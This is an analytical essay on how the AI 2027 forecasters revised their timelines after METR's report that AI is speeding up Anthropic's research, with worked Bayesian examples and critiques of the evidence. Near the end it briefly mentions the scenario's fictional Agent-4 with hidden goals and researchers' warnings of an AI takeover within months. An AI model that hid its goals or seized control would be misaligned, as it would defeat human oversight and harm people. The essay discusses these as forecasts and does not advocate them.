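The dates moved less in August, but the method changed more. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, which gives

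time = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which changes in Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date would be November 2027. If present uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it would be the spring of 2030.

The team also compares the pace of real events with the scenario's. It found events moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in its first assessment and at 70–90% by August. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the team's own estimate of uplift was only 17% of the predicted level. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. But uplift is the more important quantity, because the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up research, which was the subject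 of METR's November report.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave them training data and test scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 staff members.

Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

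METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think any of these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic staff told METR that AI still mostly assists researchers, though METR saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

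### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues combined these estimates and put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

They point out that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By *AI 2027*'s arithmetic, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress to be 2.4 times as fast, since (2.4 + 1)/2 = 1.7. Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to run, so AI must speed up the rest of their work by a factor of more than 2.4.

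Lifland and colleagues conclude that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the story, but that lead depends on the conversion. In the story, the multiplier for algorithms is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so a multiplier of 2.4 in autumn 2026 would put Anthropic close to the story's schedule. Either way, this is a large change from the 17% the critic had cited.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

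In the AI Futures Model, each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain input, such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves. The model repeatedly draws a value from each range and simulates how AI progress would unfold. In August, Kokotajlo's ranges were the most aggressive on the team, yet fewer than 4% of his simulations had AI speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026.

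After METR's report, the team left the ranges alone and discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. This is Bayesian conditioning, carried out by counting:

P(date | match) = P(date and match) / P(match).

The numbers in the next table are invented. Of 10,000 simulations, 385 have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, and 151 of those also have a speed-up of about 1.2 in May.

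| Superhuman AI researcher arrives | All simulations | Match in November | Match in November and May |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | 500 (5%) | 200 (52%) | 40 (26%) |
| July–December 2027 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (26%) | 60 (40%) |
| 2028 or later | 8,500 (85%) | 85 (22%) | 51 (34%) |

The median starts in 2028 or later, moves to the first half of 2027 after the first filter, and then moves to the second half of 2027 after the second filter. In the team's real model, filtering on the November figure alone gave a median of February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May also made the forecast slower.

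Evidence of an earlier speed-up delays the forecast because, with the November figure fixed, a higher figure for May means that the speed-up has grown more slowly since then. If the speed-up was 1.1 in May, its excess over 1 grew sevenfold in six months, from 0.1 to 0.7, and if the excess kept multiplying at that rate, the speed-up would reach 4 in another four and a half months. If it was 1.2 in May, the excess grew only three and a half times, and the speed-up would take seven months to reach 4. In most simulations that matched the November figure, the speed-up had grown faster than the May estimate allows, so the second filter removed many of the fastest ones.

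The team also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
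| Keep only simulations that match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. The filtered model gives the earliest date, partly because it includes this acceleration and partly because its surviving simulations usually start from AI with better research judgement. The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, since most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, most of the dates are too early.

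### Testing the inference

The estimate of 1.7 combines two uncertain figures. This table shows how the AI-driven speed-up changes with each of them.

| Anthropic's overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the acceleration | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times normal | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times normal | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both figures in the top row fall between those values, so the low end of METR's range would have needed little explanation. At the high end, even 1.7 is too low.

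METR itself gave reasons to doubt the overall pace. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's real usefulness. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress since then look like an acceleration.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold overall acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. This 1.7 is not the AI-driven figure that Lifland and colleagues calculated. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the trend.

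In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos was a single data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later data address much of Todd's objection, because they include several newer models and METR could examine how much compute went into training. Epoch AI's explanation is harder to rule out, because a new method can speed up progress for a year or two without AI doing any of the research. METR agrees that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

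The cause of the acceleration matters more for the forecast than its exact size. A better training method may give a one-off boost, but if AI is speeding up the research, each improvement helps to produce the next. METR's 80% figure is therefore crucial, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the figure.

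In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. His agreement is useful because he can see the data, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like rapid progress. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a lower estimate, because it had promised stricter security and monitoring once AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point, but METR thought the public version of that assessment understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development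 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The evidence from Anthropic's staff is public but weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports informal polls in which users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster company progress. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

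METR studied only one company. This limitation is less serious because in *AI 2027* one leading company is enough to start an intelligence explosion. But when a company is catching up with its rivals, its AI can improve faster than the best AI in the world. Todd thought Anthropic's revenue growth might slow for this reason once it had caught up with OpenAI. Similar data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether progress has sped up across the leading companies.

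### When a model has just failed

Filtering treats the estimate of 1.7 as certain. In the invented example, 78% of the simulations that match in November reach the milestone by the end of 2027, compared with 12% of those that don't match. Someone who is only 60% sure that the speed-up is about 1.7 should combine the two:

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 12% ≈ 52%.

Doubt about the measurement alone lowers the probability from 78% to about even.

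The model itself also deserves less trust than before. Suppose someone was 90% confident in it and gave the other 10% to the possibility that AI research works in some different way, under which a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. Under the model it had a 4% chance. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 55%.

Filtering cannot make this correction, because the remaining simulations all come from the same model. Lifland and colleagues tested several explanations for the failure, including different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion. Depending on which explanation is right, the true date could be later or even earlier than the filtered forecast.

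The surviving simulations can already be checked against evidence about AI's research judgement. In a typical one, AI matched the judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026. McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. That is compatible with the simulations, since a median researcher may not make those contributions either. But if Anthropic's AI turned out to have much worse judgement than a median researcher, the simulations would have matched METR's figure for the wrong reason, and their early dates would deserve little weight.

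Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the team moved in the right direction but worries that some people are now overreacting. Small differences in an exponential trend can shift its dates a lot. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

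A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had earlier asked how much the team changes its estimates in response to each new data point. Forecasters can reasonably make large revisions or change direction, but their revisions shouldn't be predictable, because anyone who expects to shorten their timelines next month should shorten them today. The team has now shortened its timelines three times in a row, which fits Zvi's complaint. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the team had been too slow to react.

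### The assumption that nobody slows down

The November dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI progress by much, as the August dates were on companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no substantial slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one. If a substantial slowdown is 20% likely, the overall probability is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

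The condition may also become less likely to hold as evidence for the forecast grows. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments agreed to a pause in the spring and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

Anthropic has already slowed down slightly. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment first. It has also promised to leave each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for the first two weeks, but neither decision binds other companies.

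Tech Trenches questions whether outsiders could verify the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. The delay hardly affects the forecast, because even if every later step slipped by the full six weeks, a superhuman AI researcher due in the summer of 2027 would still arrive that year.

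### Which parts of the story gain support

When *AI 2027* appeared, Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Its authors now think the timing of its central event is likely if nobody intervenes. METR's report supports them on how quickly AI-assisted research has begun to accelerate, but the scenario soon goes far beyond anything METR measured. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 50 by September 2027, while the estimate for Anthropic implies about 2.4. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

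METR measured how fast Anthropic's AI improves, not its goals, so the data don't support the scenario's claim that Agent-4 has hidden goals. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one, but the acceleration data don't test either judgement. Nor do they show whether an oversight committee would vote to continue, or whether power would end up with a few dozen executives and officials, as Alexander expected if alignment succeeded. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", could accept METR's figures and still reject most of the plot.

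Some of the most alarming reactions to the report combined the two questions. Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said an AI takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months. METR's estimate can justify the timing in these warnings, but the claim that people would fail to control the AI needs a separate argument.

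The same evidence about speed can change two forecasters' overall risk estimates by very different amounts. Suppose the new evidence leads Anna and Clara, the imaginary forecasters who agree about speed but not about danger, to raise the weight of the fast scenario from 25% to 60% and reduce the other two in proportion. Anna, who puts the risk of catastrophe under fast progress at 40%, would raise her overall estimate from 16.6% to 27.5%. Clara, who puts that risk at 10%, would raise hers from 9.1% to only 9.5%.
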